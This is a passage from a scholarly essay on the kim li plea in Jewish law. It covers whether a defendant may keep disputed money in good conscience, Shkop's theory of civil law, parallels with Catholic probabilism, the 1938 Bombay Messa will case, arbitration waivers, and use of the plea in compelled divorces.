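| The defendant's custom (Karo) | Simeon pays | Simeon keeps the coins |
| The court's custom, where it follows Karo | Simeon pays | Simeon keeps the coins |
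| The court's custom, where it follows Isserles | Simeon keeps the coins | Simeon pays |
| Inaction is safer | Simeon keeps the coins | Simeon keeps the coins |

Abraham ha-Levi, an Egyptian rabbi, supported following the defendant's custom in his responsa, *Ginat Veradim*. When a Sephardi had to defend himself before a court that followed Isserles, ha-Levi let him rely on Karo because a claimant generally has to go to the defendant. Azulai and his teachers agreed, and Azulai found support in a responsum by Nissim of Gerona, who had ruled that a town could not impose its enactments on a husband from elsewhere.

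Abraham Yitzhaki, a rabbi in Jerusalem, preferred the court's custom. He would not let a defendant rely on Karo where judges followed Isserles, or plead against Karo in the Land of Israel. This fits the view that the plea concerns the judges' doubt and not the litigant's belief, since judges who follow Isserles are not in doubt merely because a litigant is Sephardi. To defend ha-Levi's rule, Machta suggests thinking of the judges as the litigants' agents, whose job is to apply the law the litigants live by. The drawback of Yitzhaki's rule is that the result depends on where the case is heard, which gives the parties a reason to dispute the choice of court before they argue the claim itself.

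The hardest case is in the first column, before a court that follows Karo. Simeon's own code and the local practice both require him to pay, but he wants to avoid paying by citing Isserles. Algazi saw a reason to let him. If Reuben held the coins, he could cite Isserles and keep them, so it seems absurd that Simeon can't do the same when Reuben sues. Rabbi Elijah Illouz argued that Sephardim had accepted Karo only for lawsuits between people who live under the same law. Otherwise, he wrote, the Sephardi would always be at a disadvantage.

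If judges followed the defendant's custom, Simeon would lose both ways on this question. He would pay when an Ashkenazi sued him and get nothing when he sued an Ashkenazi. But on questions where Isserles is harder on defendants than Karo, the Ashkenazi would lose both ways. Whether either community does worse overall depends on how often each code favours defendants and how much money is at stake. The result is still unfair in a single lawsuit, because another Sephardi's win in a different case does not help Simeon.

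Reuben would be taking money to which Isserles gives him no right, but Simeon has the same difficulty, because Karo gives him no right to keep it. Reischer answered that when decisors disagree, leaving money where it is counts as doing nothing, which is safer than taking it. Yosef used this to rule that a court shouldn't rely on Karo to take money from a Sephardi and give it to an Ashkenazi. If judges left the money with the defendant whenever the two codes disagreed, Reuben would win only when both supported him.

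Machta connects this to the dispute between Bacharach and Reischer. If Sephardim accept Karo's rulings as certain, Simeon knows he owes the money and can't excuse himself by saying he is merely doing nothing. In that case neither man has a right to the coins under his own law, and Machta thinks they should both give them up or agree on a compromise. If Sephardim follow Karo only as a rule for acting when in doubt, Reischer's answer works, but then it is unclear why a Sephardi can't plead kim li against Karo when another Sephardi sues him.

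Illouz's reading avoids this problem by making the acceptance of Karo's rulings depend on who is suing. Karo's ruling is then final between two Sephardim, but Simeon doesn't have to pay an Ashkenazi who, as defendant, could have kept the money under his own code.

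## Whether the defendant may keep the money in good conscience

All these limits concern what judges may order. Suppose Simeon's plea falls within them and the court dismisses Reuben's claim. Simeon must still decide whether he may keep the 1,000 coins, which ten decisors would have made him pay.

A court can be right to leave money with someone who ought to give it up. If Simeon borrowed the coins and falsely denies it, and Reuben has no witnesses, the judges must dismiss the claim, but Simeon is still a thief. Abraham, in *Study and Halachic Rulings*, says that such a man must return the money "to satisfy Heaven", a rabbinic phrase for a duty owed before God that no court will enforce.

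In the case of the 1,000 coins, Simeon isn't lying, because nobody disputes the facts. But he doesn't know whether the law entitles Reuben to the money, so he may be keeping what he owes.

### Basan's problem

Yehiel Basan (1550–1625) seems to have been the first to ask how a defendant can keep the disputed money in good conscience. (Machta calls him Yehezkel, but Shimon Shkop calls him Yehiel, as does *These Are Matters Which Shatter Roofs*, Ozar's 2020 study of Shkop.) The Torah forbids theft, and a person in doubt about a Torah prohibition has to be strict. Yitzchak Zukron, in a 2024 lecture on monetary doubt, gives the example of a piece of fat that may be of the kind the Torah forbids. Nobody may eat it by saying that he holds like a decisor who permits it, and Zukron reports that Basan asked why money should be any different.

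Rashba thought that the Torah itself required people to be strict in doubt, while Maimonides thought that the rabbis had added this requirement. If Maimonides is right, the rabbis could presumably have exempted money. But Ozar explains that Shkop thought a doubtful act could be harmful even on Maimonides's view. Someone who eats meat that might be pork may break no rule about doubts, but if it is pork, he has still eaten forbidden meat. Similarly, an exemption for doubtful money wouldn't help Simeon if the coins were Reuben's.

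The rabbis of the Talmud treated doubts about prohibitions differently from doubts about money. AllDaf's *Safek Isur and Safek Mamon* summarizes a case in which a husband tells his wife's agent to "carry" a divorce document to her. Rav was unsure whether the agent had thereby received it on her behalf, which would make the divorce immediate. If the husband dies childless before she gets it, the rabbis are strict both ways. She needs the formal release that a childless widow gets from her husband's brother, but she may not marry the brother, because the divorce may have been valid. When a debtor uses the word "carry" in sending money to his creditor, the rabbis follow the existing presumption instead.

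It isn't always clear whether a case involves a doubt about money or a doubt about a prohibition. Suppose a man puts down a coin and says, "This is for charity," then puts down another and says, "And this." The rabbis could not decide whether he had pledged the second coin. According to a study on the Daat website, the Rosh, Rashba and Nachmanides ruled that he must give it, as they would in a doubt about a prohibition. Nissim of Gerona was astonished, because the Talmud in *Chullin* is lenient to the defendant when the poor have a doubtful claim to money.

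Basan himself answered that judges can't be strict with one litigant without being lenient to the other, a point Israel Lipschutz later made too. If they took the coins from Simeon to keep him from stealing, Reuben might become the thief instead.

This is a good reason for judges not to order Simeon to be strict, but a weaker one for Simeon not to be strict with himself. Abraham points out that when both litigants say they know the facts, only the judges are in doubt, so neither litigant has anything to be strict about. Basan's question matters when the defendant himself is unsure. If Reuben is certain that he lent the coins and Simeon can't remember, Simeon could avoid any risk of theft by paying, and Reuben would run no risk by accepting.

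Reuben's certainty should count, because a person's certainty counts even in ritual law. In one of Zukron's examples, two pairs of witnesses disagree about whether a woman is free to marry. The Talmud lets her marry one of the witnesses who say she is, since they are both certain of it.

Basan's answer also fails when a majority of decisors opposes the defendant, which is where the kim li plea is most controversial. Ritual law follows the majority, so if theft worked like forbidden fat, Reuben could rely on his ten decisors and take the coins without worrying, while Simeon, with only two, would have good reason to worry.

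Even if both men ran the same risk, it wouldn't follow that Simeon may have the coins. Eybeschütz asked why the court doesn't hold them until the truth comes out, as it does with the disputed deposit. Shkop similarly thought that judges should not leave matters as they are until the two men reach an agreement.

Moses Sofer, a leading authority in early nineteenth-century Hungary, tried a different explanation. A man who is strict about food gives up only his own meal, but a man who is strict about money also gives up part of his descendants' inheritance, and he can't be strict on their behalf. This seems weak, because a man may give his money to charity, which also leaves his heirs with less.

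Judah Kahana reported another answer from scholars of his day, who argued that ritual law also relies on presumptions. Meat is forbidden while the animal is alive, so it stays forbidden if the slaughter was doubtful, and a woman whose divorce is doubtful stays married. They said that money stays with its possessor for the same reason. Kahana replied that presumptions differ in strength. It may be reasonable to assume that a thing still belongs to the last person known to have owned it, but courts also protect people who merely hold a thing, as with the two men and the garment. He argued that nobody would rely on so weak a presumption in ritual law.

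### Did the Torah forbid doubtful theft?

Eybeschütz held that the Torah forbids only definite theft, so if the law leaves doubtful money with the defendant, he breaks no prohibition by keeping it, even if it really belonged to the claimant.

Eybeschütz had precedents for a prohibition that applies only when the facts are certain. A *mamzer*, the child of one of several kinds of forbidden union, may not marry most other Jews, but Torah law imposes this restriction only when the child's status is certain. Eybeschütz thought the same was true wherever the burden rule applies, including for the prohibition on withholding a worker's wages. He concluded that Simeon owes nothing even to Heaven.

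Shkop objected that the precedents count against him. In each, the Talmud derives the exception from a verse, but nobody has found a verse or Talmudic passage that permits doubtful theft. The burden rule can't be such a source, because Rav Ashi says it rests on common sense and needs no verse.

Shkop also pointed to a case in which a doubtful possessor does owe something. When Reuben says he is certain he lent Simeon money and Simeon says he doesn't know, the court leaves the money with Simeon, but he has to pay if he wants to satisfy Heaven. This duty is hard to explain if the Torah permits him to keep the money.

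Abraham's further difficulty with the answer is that Eybeschütz may have derived the exception from the reasons for the burden rule, which concern judges. A court needs grounds for acting, and liars would otherwise sue everyone, so judges should leave the money with Simeon. But Basan was asking what Simeon himself should do, and Simeon can pay Reuben without encouraging liars to sue.

The exception may also permit too much. Zukron asks about a man who finds something in the street and doesn't know whether it has an owner. If doubtful theft is permitted, he could apparently take it, unless he is barred by the separate duty to return lost property.

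### Shkop on ownership and theft

Kahana had suggested that the Torah forbids taking something only if it belongs to another person *according to the law*. Shkop turned this into a general theory in the fifth part of *Sha'arei Yosher*, his main work.

He argued that Basan had the order wrong. Basan asks whether Simeon might be stealing and uses the answer to decide who gets the coins. But whether Simeon is stealing depends on who owns the coins. The Torah's prohibition on stealing applies only if the coins are Reuben's, so it can't be used to establish that they are.

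Shkop argued from the case of a child who steals. Children are exempt from the commandments, yet a court must make the child return what he took. Shkop concluded that the owner's right comes from a law of property that people can work out by reason, rather than from the commandment against theft. He called this law *torat ha-mishpatim*, roughly "the theory of civil law". The Torah adds particular rules to it, such as the rules about witnesses. Abraham notes that this law comes first in logic, not in time, and that another society could have different rules of property.

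The burden rule belongs to this civil law. When the judges apply it and leave the coins with Simeon, they decide who owns them, so no doubt about theft remains. Shkop's answer also deals with the objections to Basan. The majority of decisors would matter if Simeon were weighing the risk of a sin, but under Shmuel's rule that majority doesn't give Reuben the coins, so Simeon doesn't risk a sin by keeping them.

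Unlike Eybeschütz, Shkop thought that doubtful theft was forbidden, but that it almost never happened because the law has a rule for nearly every doubt about property. His exception depends on a Talmudic opinion that the Torah's ban on theft doesn't cover property belonging to non-Jews. If someone who accepts that opinion doesn't know whether an owner is Jewish, no rule of property resolves the doubt, so Shkop would forbid him to take the property, while Eybeschütz's reasoning would permit it. Ozar adds that for Shkop a non-Jew still owns what someone has stolen from him, and that the thief has a legal duty to return it.

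Scholars disagree about what this civil law can require by itself. Avi Sagi compares it to natural law, a set of duties that reason can discover without revelation. Shai Wozner thinks it only defines who owns or owes what, and that people have to act on those definitions only because God commands them to. Ozar defends Sagi's view, citing Shkop's statement that a debtor is already obliged to pay before the Torah commands it. Shkop was puzzled that anyone could be obliged without a command. He answered that reason is why people accept God's commands in the first place. Yehoshua Yagel, whom Zukron quotes, says reason has legal force only because the Torah requires judges to do justice.

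One later book suggests that Basan might have agreed with Shkop. If judges can't be strict with money, and the Torah doesn't settle every case, then God must have meant people to settle the rest by reasoning. On this reading, Basan argued that a civil law must exist, and Shkop explained what it does.

Shkop's theory is the best of these answers for facts that nobody can establish, but if the burden rule makes the coins Simeon's, it is unclear why he should owe anything to Heaven. Shkop used that duty to argue against Eybeschütz, and it seems to count against his own theory too.

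Abraham's treatment of the liar suggests a solution. He says that "you shall not steal" refers to legal ownership of the money, but that someone who knows he took it must still give it back. A court's ruling can settle who legally owns the coins without changing what happened. Even if Simeon can't remember whether he borrowed 100 coins, he either did or didn't, and paying ensures that he doesn't keep money he owes.

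### A right to rely on two decisors

Jacob Castro's account of the plea reverses the order of Shkop's. For Shkop, the court first decides whose money it is, and that decision determines whether keeping it is theft. On Machta's reading of Castro, Simeon first has the right to rely on an opinion in an emergency, as one may rely on Rabbi Eliezer's, and that right stops the court from taking the coins.

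This clears Simeon's conscience more directly than anything else in the debate, but it doesn't explain why an unpopular opinion is enough to clear him. Machta suggests that Castro could adopt Eybeschütz's view that the Torah doesn't forbid doubtful theft. Castro would then need a source for that view as well.

Reuben, who relies on ten decisors, also poses a problem for Castro's account. If two decisors are enough to entitle Simeon to treat the coins as his own, ten should entitle Reuben to do the same. Both men are then acting properly, and the court still needs a reason to favour one of them. It can favour Simeon because he has the coins, but then the burden rule decides the case, and his right to rely on the two decisors only excuses him for keeping them.

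Losing a lawsuit is also not obviously an emergency. The case of a man who would go hungry without the coins is much closer to Castro's precedent than that of a rich man who would rather not pay.

### What a successful defendant may still owe

Benveniste asked whether someone who wins with a kim li plea should pay anyway to satisfy Heaven. Machta ties this question to the dispute over whether the plea counts as a certain claim. If it does, both men are certain and Simeon owes nothing more. If it is uncertain, as ibn Lev thought, Simeon is like a man who can't remember whether he borrowed money, and under the Shulchan Aruch he should pay to satisfy Heaven. Machta thinks Simeon should probably pay even on Colon's view, because Colon called the plea weak and only compared it to a certain claim.

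The plea would then have an awkward result. The judges would search the literature for decisors who support Simeon and dismiss the claim on their authority, but Simeon, if he is pious, would still pay the full 1,000 coins.

But the comparison with the forgotten loan isn't exact. The duty to Heaven in the Talmud's case arises when the claimant is sure and the defendant isn't, and there Reuben knows that he lent the money. When only the law is in dispute, both men are unsure. If nobody alive can decide between Rashi and Rabbenu Tam, Reuben can be no surer than Simeon which decisors read the Talmud correctly.

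When the parties dispute a loan, Heaven knows what happened even if the court doesn't, but when the law itself is disputed, there is a hidden answer only if one of the opinions is the true one. *Jewish Judicial Process* (1979) describes two positions. Some medieval Talmudists inclined to the view that every question has a single correct ruling, which accords with God's will. Others can be read as allowing several valid rulings, though the evidence is mostly indirect, because most of the great rabbis were practitioners and not philosophers of law. If there is one correct ruling, Simeon may owe the money, and a cautious man has a reason to pay. If both opinions are valid, he has no hidden debt to worry about, although he may still decide that it is decent to pay.

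Simeon's private doubt can also affect other people. A man betroths a woman by giving her something of value that belongs to him. In another lecture, Abraham takes up Kahana's question about a possessor who was unsure, won against a claimant who was sure, and then used the money for a betrothal. The couple are betrothed if the money is fully his, but if his ownership is still in doubt, the betrothal is also in doubt.

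### The Catholic doctrine of probabilism

In Basan's lifetime, Catholic theologians were also arguing about what a person may do in good conscience when respected authorities disagree. In 1577 Bartolomé de Medina, a Dominican friar at Salamanca (not Samuel de Medina, the rabbi in Salonica), wrote that a person may follow a probable opinion even if the opposite opinion is more probable. This doctrine became known as probabilism. By "probable" Medina meant supported by good reasons or respected authors, not more likely than not to be true. His opponents held that a person must follow the better-supported opinion, or even the safer one.

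Ben-Menahem compares the plea with this doctrine, and the resemblance is closest in an argument that the Jesuit Francisco Suárez took from property law. Lawyers had a maxim that in doubtful cases the possessor is in the stronger position. Suárez applied it to freedom. A person already possesses his freedom, so a moral rule that would restrict it must be proved, just as a claimant must prove his case. If the authorities disagree about whether the rule exists, it remains unproved and he may do as he likes.

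Suárez's argument raises the question of who counts as the possessor, which also divided Rav Nachman and Rava. Alphonsus Liguori, an eighteenth-century bishop and moral theologian, held that freedom is in possession when the doubt is whether a law ever applied. If the law certainly applied but may since have ended, he held that the law is in possession. Jewish law makes much the same distinction between a defendant who can't remember borrowing and one who can't remember repaying.

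Blaise Pascal attacked probabilism in his *Provincial Letters* of 1656 and 1657 through a fictional Jesuit, who explains that a single serious author can make an opinion probable, and that a priest hearing confession must absolve anyone who follows it, even if the priest disagrees. Pascal objected that with enough authors to choose from, a person could find permission for almost anything. Solomon Luria had made a similar complaint about kim li a century earlier. The requirement of at least two decisors does little to meet this objection, since a determined litigant can usually find a second.

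The popes condemned laxism, the worst excesses of probabilism, but not probabilism itself. Alexander VII issued lists of forbidden propositions in 1665 and 1666, including the proposition that an opinion in a book by a recent author counts as probable until Rome rejects it. Innocent XI's longer list of 1679 included the claim that even slight probability makes an action prudent. Rabbis faced the same questions about recent books and thinly supported opinions, but had no authority comparable to the pope to settle them.

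Innocent also condemned the view that a judge may decide a case by the less probable opinion. On the Shakh's argument, a court that accepts a kim li plea backed by two decisors against ten does not do this, though it may appear to. The judges leave the money with the defendant without adopting the opinion of the two.

### Why only money?

Radzyner notes that Ben-Menahem, in comparing kim li with probabilism, emphasizes that kim li applies only to money. A Jew with a doubt about food can't choose the lenient opinion in this way, even if a respected authority holds it. Probabilism was a general doctrine of conscience that applied to fasting and working on holy days as well as to contracts, though Innocent XI ruled it out where the validity of a sacrament was at stake.

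The kim li plea applies only where somebody else may lose money. This restriction is nearly the reverse of what one might expect. Probabilism gives a person the most freedom in cases like eating on a doubtful fast day, where he takes nothing from anyone else.

Some authorities have loosened the restriction slightly. According to Radzyner, several let a defendant use the plea to escape an oath. Abraham Zvi Hirsch Eisenstadt, a nineteenth-century commentator, considered whether a father could use it when a court wants to force him to hire a teacher for his son, by saying that he follows the opinion that courts don't enforce this commandment. The duty to teach a son is religious, although hiring a teacher costs money.

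Limiting the plea to money makes sense if the plea comes from the judges' doubt. Judges have a rule that leaves money with its holder when the claim is unproved, but no such rule lets anyone eat fat that may be forbidden. The limit is harder to explain on Castro's account, which most resembles probabilism. If relying on a minority opinion can clear a man of theft, it should be able to clear him of eating forbidden food too, and his account gives no obvious basis for treating the two differently. The account based on the judges' doubt explains the limit best, but it helps least in deciding whether Simeon may keep the money.

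### Ben-Menahem's defence of the plea

Scholars such as Menachem Elon have treated the plea as a threat to orderly judging. Arye Edrei, Shai Wozner and Suzanne Last Stone, introducing a volume of essays in Ben-Menahem's honour, describe a common view that the plea is a failure of the legal system, which can't impose its rulings on the parties. Ben-Menahem thinks these critics misunderstand Jewish law because they assume that a legal system should give each question one enforceable answer. In his view, Jewish law sometimes contains two opposed solutions at once, and the plea is a practical form of that pluralism.

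This fits his wider work, in which he regards the lack of a central authority since the destruction of the Temple as a strength of Jewish law because it left room for communities with different traditions. He also argues that the Babylonian Talmud lets judges depart from the rules to reach a just result in a particular case. Judges with that freedom might be able to refuse the plea to a rogue, which would make the plea less dangerous than Eybeschütz feared.

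Ben-Menahem is right that a legal system can tolerate disagreement without breaking down. Ashkenazim and Sephardim have lived under different rulings for centuries. Whether both rulings must be true is a separate question, and scholars of the Talmud disagree about it. A community may let people follow either opinion simply because it can't tell which is right, and in that case we can't infer from its tolerance whether Simeon owes the coins.

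The defence is weaker at explaining why Simeon, rather than Reuben, may choose between the opinions. If the law contains two valid solutions, one gives the coins to Reuben and the other leaves them with Simeon. Simeon gets to choose because he holds the coins, but pluralism by itself gives no reason to let him. Two communities with different customs can each follow their own, but two litigants can't both have the same 1,000 coins, and Reuben has to abide by an opinion that he and most decisors reject.

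## The plea in modern courts and in divorce cases

In the 1930s the kim li plea came up before British judges in Bombay, in a dispute over a rich man's will. Isaac Herzog, the Ashkenazi chief rabbi, was still ashamed of the case about twelve years later. In a passage that opens Radzyner's study, he writes that the whole trial depended on kim li, and that the judges and lawyers joked about the phrase even at their banquets. He feared the plea would make it almost impossible to give any judgment under Torah law.

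### A will from Aden

The dead man was Bunin Menahem Messa, a merchant in Aden, in southern Arabia. An article that Radzyner cites calls him "the Rothschild of Aden", and the ANU Museum lists the Messas among the town's leading Jewish families. He owned half of a trading firm and ran it with his brother and nephews.

In July 1919 Messa wrote a will that divided his half of the firm into twelve parts. His only son, Moses, got two. A grandson, a nephew and three grandnephews got seven between them, and the will did not mention the other three. Messa died in October 1922. Without the will Moses would inherit everything, so he set out to overturn it.

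Moses began by collecting rabbinic opinions. According to Kestenbaum's *Pesak Din* (2018), an auction note on a pamphlet printed in Jerusalem in 1923, five of the city's rabbinical courts agreed that the will was void, including the court of Abraham Isaac Kook, the chief rabbi. The note suggests that Moses went to so many courts because the city's communities were quarrelling.

In June 1925 a court in Alexandria also held the will void, but its judgment covered only the property in Egypt. The rest of the dispute went from Aden to the Bombay High Court, which had jurisdiction over Aden when the suit began. The trial judge, Justice Rangnekar, ruled for Moses. Two executors and a legatee appealed, and on 7 March 1938 Chief Justice John Beaumont and Justice B. J. Wadia dismissed the appeal.

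*Menahem Mesha Menahem Messa vs Moses Bunin Menahem Messa* (Beaumont, 1938) explains that their main reason, which was unrelated to kim li, was that the will took the form of a gift, and under Jewish law a man can give only definite property that he already possesses. A partner in a going firm can't point to any particular asset as his own, so Messa had nothing definite to give. Messa had also kept the will in a sealed envelope, though Jewish law required him to hand it to the beneficiaries or to someone acting for them. He could have left them the same shares through a conditional bond.

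Both judges described the plea. Beaumont understood it as a rule that a possessor who can cite two texts in his favour may "call Kimli", after which nobody can defeat his title. Moses, as the heir, was the possessor, and his lawyer had cited more than two texts but had not called Kimli. Beaumont would have ignored the call anyway, because he considered it a rule of procedure that conflicted with the Indian Evidence Act by making judges stop their inquiry at a certain point and exclude admissible evidence.

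Herzog's statement that everything depended on kim li doesn't fit the appeal. He may have had the trial in mind, since Beaumont mentions that Rangnekar discussed the doctrine, and Radzyner writes that the British court's judgment shows the doctrine's influence. Herzog also says that the trial followed "the rulings of our courts", by which he probably meant the rulings Moses collected in Jerusalem.

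Beaumont wrote that he and Wadia had to "make up our minds as best we can" about Jewish law. This resembles Michael Abraham's view that competent judges should rule as they think right. But Beaumont was right to call the plea procedural only if it is a rule for judges in doubt. If Castro was right that a possessor has his own right to rely on a minority opinion, the plea is part of the law of property, and a court that applied Jewish law to the estate should have respected it. The judges didn't have to decide which view was correct, because Moses won without the plea.

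### Signing the plea away

Many rabbinical courts that hear monetary cases avoid the plea through the arbitration agreement that the parties sign before the hearing. This agreement gives the judges their powers and can exclude kim li.

Zalman Nechemia Goldberg, an Israeli rabbinical judge, held that the usual wording already does this. As his student Yossef Carmel reports in the Yeshiva.co article, litigants often authorize a court to decide "for strict law or for compromise". Goldberg thought these words let the judges choose between disputed opinions, and that the defendant can then no longer plead kim li. His reasoning was presumably that a man who has agreed to a compromise that no decisor supports can hardly object when the judges follow a decisor he would not have chosen.

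The agreement used by Carmel's own court explicitly allows the judges to rule regardless of kim li. Radzyner cites clause 7 of the arbitration agreement used by Israel's association of monetary courts as another example.

Under the Shakh's rule, Reuben would have to show that the ten decisors are right. But if Simeon has promised to pay whatever the judges decide, Reuben has to prove only the promise and the decision. He also has less reason to worry that he is taking money that isn't his, since Simeon agreed to the process.

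Judges who have this power still need some way to use it. In a position paper of 2019, Hillel Geffen proposed four things they might follow. Abraham's reply to the paper reproduces its summary, and the English translation of that reply attributes the paper to the Eretz Hemdah institute. This seems to be a mistake, because Radzyner's citation gives the publisher as Mishpetei Eretz, a different institute. Geffen's four criteria are:

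- the majority of decisors;
- the usual practice of rabbinical courts;
- the custom of the country;
- state law, if it agrees with one of the opinions in Jewish law.

Geffen cites earlier authorities for each of them. For the custom of the country, he cites the Shakh's commentary on the Shulchan Aruch, not *Tokfo Kohen*.

The last criterion could let a minority opinion help the claimant, which the plea never does. If two decisors support Reuben, the claimant, and ten oppose him, the judges may still follow the two if state law agrees with them.

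The four criteria can also conflict. Most decisors might make Simeon pay when the courts usually don't, and the summary leaves the choice between criteria to the judges' discretion without ranking them. It recommends more firmly that a court, with the parties' consent, apply one body of law to everyone who appears before it, including litigants from different communities. The judges would then not have to decide whether a Sephardi can rely on Isserles, but one of the two litigants will be judged by rules his own community doesn't follow.

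Ovadia Yosef wanted nearly the opposite. According to the paper's notes, he held that courts should apply the plea as widely as possible, and his ruling for the divorced mother in Petah Tikva follows that view. In his view, the clause takes away a protection that the law gives defendants. Many of them have probably never heard of kim li, so they can't know what they are giving up when they sign. Courts now ask such people to waive a plea that Abulafia thought judges had to raise for them.

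A more basic objection is that the waiver leaves open whether the Shakh was right. If he was, a court wrongs Simeon by taking the coins without his consent. If he was mistaken, Simeon never had anything to waive. The agreement lets a court proceed without an answer, but the question returns whenever someone refuses to sign.

Once Simeon knows that two decisors support him, signing away the plea can only hurt him. One likely reason he would still sign is that Reuben might otherwise sue in a state court, where the plea is useless, as Beaumont's judgment illustrates. If so, the clause works partly because state courts are available, and it would have helped claimants much less in a town where the rabbinical court was the only one.

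The waiver makes more sense before a dispute. When Reuben lends the coins, neither man knows which legal question might come up or who would benefit from a minority opinion. Simeon also has a reason to agree, because a lender who expects to be repaid may give better terms. A bond with the waiver would protect Reuben even from opinions he had never heard of.

### A husband with epilepsy

Israel's state rabbinical courts have jurisdiction by law over the divorce of Jewish couples, so they can't ask a husband to waive the plea before they hear the case. Some judges have thought he can use it to resist a divorce, even though the plea is supposed to apply only to money.

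In Jewish law, a couple divorces when the husband willingly gives his wife a bill of divorce, called a *get*. If he gives it under improper pressure, the divorce is void. The wife is still married, so a second marriage would be adultery, and its children would be *mamzerim*, barred from most marriages.

Yet in some cases the Talmud allows a court to force a husband to give a bill of divorce by beating him until he says "I am willing". Maimonides explained that this can count as consent because every Jew really wants to keep the commandments, including the one to obey the sages, even when an evil impulse stops him. The beating weakens the impulse, so when the husband finally says he is willing, he means it. If the court had no right to force him, this explanation doesn't apply and the divorce is invalid.

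In 1833 Moses Sofer (the Chatam Sofer) considered the case of a man who had hidden his epilepsy from his bride. She found out after the wedding and wanted a divorce, but he refused. The Rosh had held that a court may compel a husband with epilepsy to grant a divorce. Mordechai ben Hillel, a thirteenth-century German scholar, cited an authority who held that it may not, and Isserles recorded both opinions.

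Sofer ruled against compulsion for two reasons. First, he thought the old disagreement depended on whether epilepsy was contagious, and the doctors of his day had concluded that it wasn't.

His second reason applies much more widely. Maimonides held that compulsion works because the husband has a duty to obey the sages and deep down wants to fulfil it. Here the sages disagree, so the husband can ask who says that he has to obey the Rosh, when perhaps he should obey Mordechai. If nobody can settle that question, there is no clear duty for him to want to fulfil, and he says "I am willing" only to stop the beating. The divorce is therefore void. Sofer added that the woman would certainly, not just possibly, still be married, even if Heaven knew that the Rosh was right.

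This last point makes the argument stronger than any the Shakh made about money. If ten decisors are right that Simeon owes the coins, a court that makes him pay has given Reuben what was his, even if the judges couldn't be sure. In Sofer's case the judges can't turn out to have been right, because the disagreement itself removes the consent that the divorce needs.

Ignoring the husband's argument also has different consequences from ignoring the plea in a money case. Radzyner writes that Ben-Menahem prefers the view that a judge in a money case must accept the plea, but that his judgment stands if he doesn't. If Sofer is right, a compelled divorce that ignores the disagreement has no effect, and the wife may not find out until she has remarried.

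Yom Tov Lipman Halperin, a nineteenth-century rabbi in Białystok, independently took a similar idea further. He considered a husband who gives the bill of divorce without being forced, because a court told him he was obliged to. Halperin held that if the husband was not in fact obliged, he acted on a mistake and the divorce is void. On this view, even a judgment that only declares a duty to divorce could make the divorce void if the judgment is wrong.

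Hayyim Hezekiah Medini, who compiled a large encyclopedia of Jewish law, questioned Sofer's reasoning by asking whether everybody knows the law. Most husbands have never heard of Mordechai ben Hillel, and a man who assumes that the court is right may well want to obey it. Simeon's ignorance doesn't matter in a money case, because the judges are the ones in doubt. But Sofer's argument depends on what the husband wants, so what the husband knows should matter a good deal.

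### The same plea, or something else?

Sofer didn't use the words "kim li" in this responsum, though others had already applied them to compelled divorce. One was Samuel ben Uri Shraga (d. 1706), in the *Beit Shmuel*, his commentary on the Shulchan Aruch. He was trying to explain a ruling by Karo about a twice-widowed woman. People feared that such a woman was dangerous to husbands, and the law told men not to marry her, but a third man might do so without knowing her history.

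The Rosh would compel the husband to divorce his wife, but without paying the sum in her marriage contract. Maimonides would let the marriage stand, and seems to have thought she was entitled to the sum. Karo ruled that the marriage stands and that she doesn't get the money. The *Beit Shmuel* explains that the husband can plead kim li twice, relying on Maimonides about the divorce and on the Rosh about the money. Neither authority gave him both results, but he gets both because he can make the plea on each question separately.

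Abraham Antebi, a rabbi in Aleppo in the first half of the nineteenth century, also ruled on a case involving epilepsy. He first said that the husband could plead kim li, but then reasoned that the plea applied to monetary disputes. Here the Rosh thought that the illness put the wife in danger, and the law is stricter about danger than about prohibitions. Antebi also counted more authorities on the Rosh's side, and concluded that the court could compel the divorce.

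Israeli judges disagreed about what Sofer had meant. Yosef Shalom Elyashiv, whose opinions greatly influenced the rabbinical courts, read him narrowly in a 1961 ruling. He held that the husband can object only if the ordinary rules for settling disputes leave the law undecided. If those rules favour compulsion, for example because most decisors support it, the husband has a duty to obey and the court may force him. Elyashiv accepted that money cases were different.

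Yehoshua Menachem Ehrenberg, who headed a rabbinical court in Tel Aviv, read Sofer broadly. He used Sasson's argument that decisors who never sat together can't outvote one another. The husband may therefore follow the minority opinion, and nobody can make him give it up. Ehrenberg wrote that if the court forces him to divorce anyway, the divorce is void even according to the decisors who think he should divorce.

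One of Sofer's own rulings supports Elyashiv. In 1823, ten years before the epilepsy case, he allowed a court to use force against a man who had no money to support his wife and refused to earn any. Authorities, including Karo and Isserles, disagreed about this too, so Sofer can't have thought that every disagreement rules out compulsion. He may have changed his mind by 1833. But his grandson, Samuel Ehrenfeld, also proposed reading the 1833 responsum narrowly, so that it wouldn't apply when a clear majority favored compulsion.

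### Who possesses what in a marriage?

A defendant pleads kim li as the possessor of what is in dispute. Anyone who argues that a husband can use the plea against a divorce therefore has to explain what he possesses.

Some authorities have answered that a husband possesses his wife. Sofer himself wrote in another responsum about taking a woman from the hand of a husband who holds her as his acquisition. Centuries earlier, Nissim of Gerona had written that a wife isn't her husband's property, and the Israeli judge Chaim Gedalia Zimbalist relied on this to exclude the kim li plea. Herzog likewise said that a husband doesn't acquire his wife as he would goods. He added that even if possession mattered, she would possess herself, so neither spouse would have an advantage.

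Solomon Zalman Lipschitz of Warsaw, a contemporary of Sofer, thought it depended on her reason for wanting the divorce. Maimonides had allowed compulsion when a wife finds her husband repulsive, because she isn't a captive who must sleep with a man she hates. Lipschitz concluded that such a woman possesses herself and needs no proof. But if she says she has committed adultery and is therefore forbidden to her husband, he is the possessor and she needs witnesses.

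Other rabbis say that the husband possesses himself. Pinchas Shapira, who heads a private court in Beit Shemesh, argues that a man's body shouldn't have less protection than his money. If judges may not take his money on the basis of a disputed opinion, they may not beat or imprison him on that basis either. This argument is more appealing than the idea that a husband owns his wife, and it doesn't depend on treating marriage as a purchase.

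But the same reasoning protects women who refuse a divorce. A medieval ban attributed to Rabbenu Gershom forbids a husband to divorce his wife against her will. In the early 1980s a man asked Israel's rabbinical appeal court to make his wife accept a divorce because she hadn't borne him children. He already had children from an earlier marriage, and authorities disagreed about whether these fulfilled the commandment to procreate. Eliezer Waldenberg wrote that she could plead kim li and remain in possession of herself. The court held that she was obliged to accept the divorce, because her marriage contract let her husband take a second wife if they were childless after ten years, but it didn't compel her.

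The argument from possession works less well for a husband's own person than for coins. Reuben loses 1,000 coins when a court leaves them with Simeon, but he can go on with his life. If the court leaves a husband in possession of himself, his wife remains married to him and can't marry anyone else. She is also in possession of herself, and the court can't leave both of them alone.

### Silberg's and Herzog's objections

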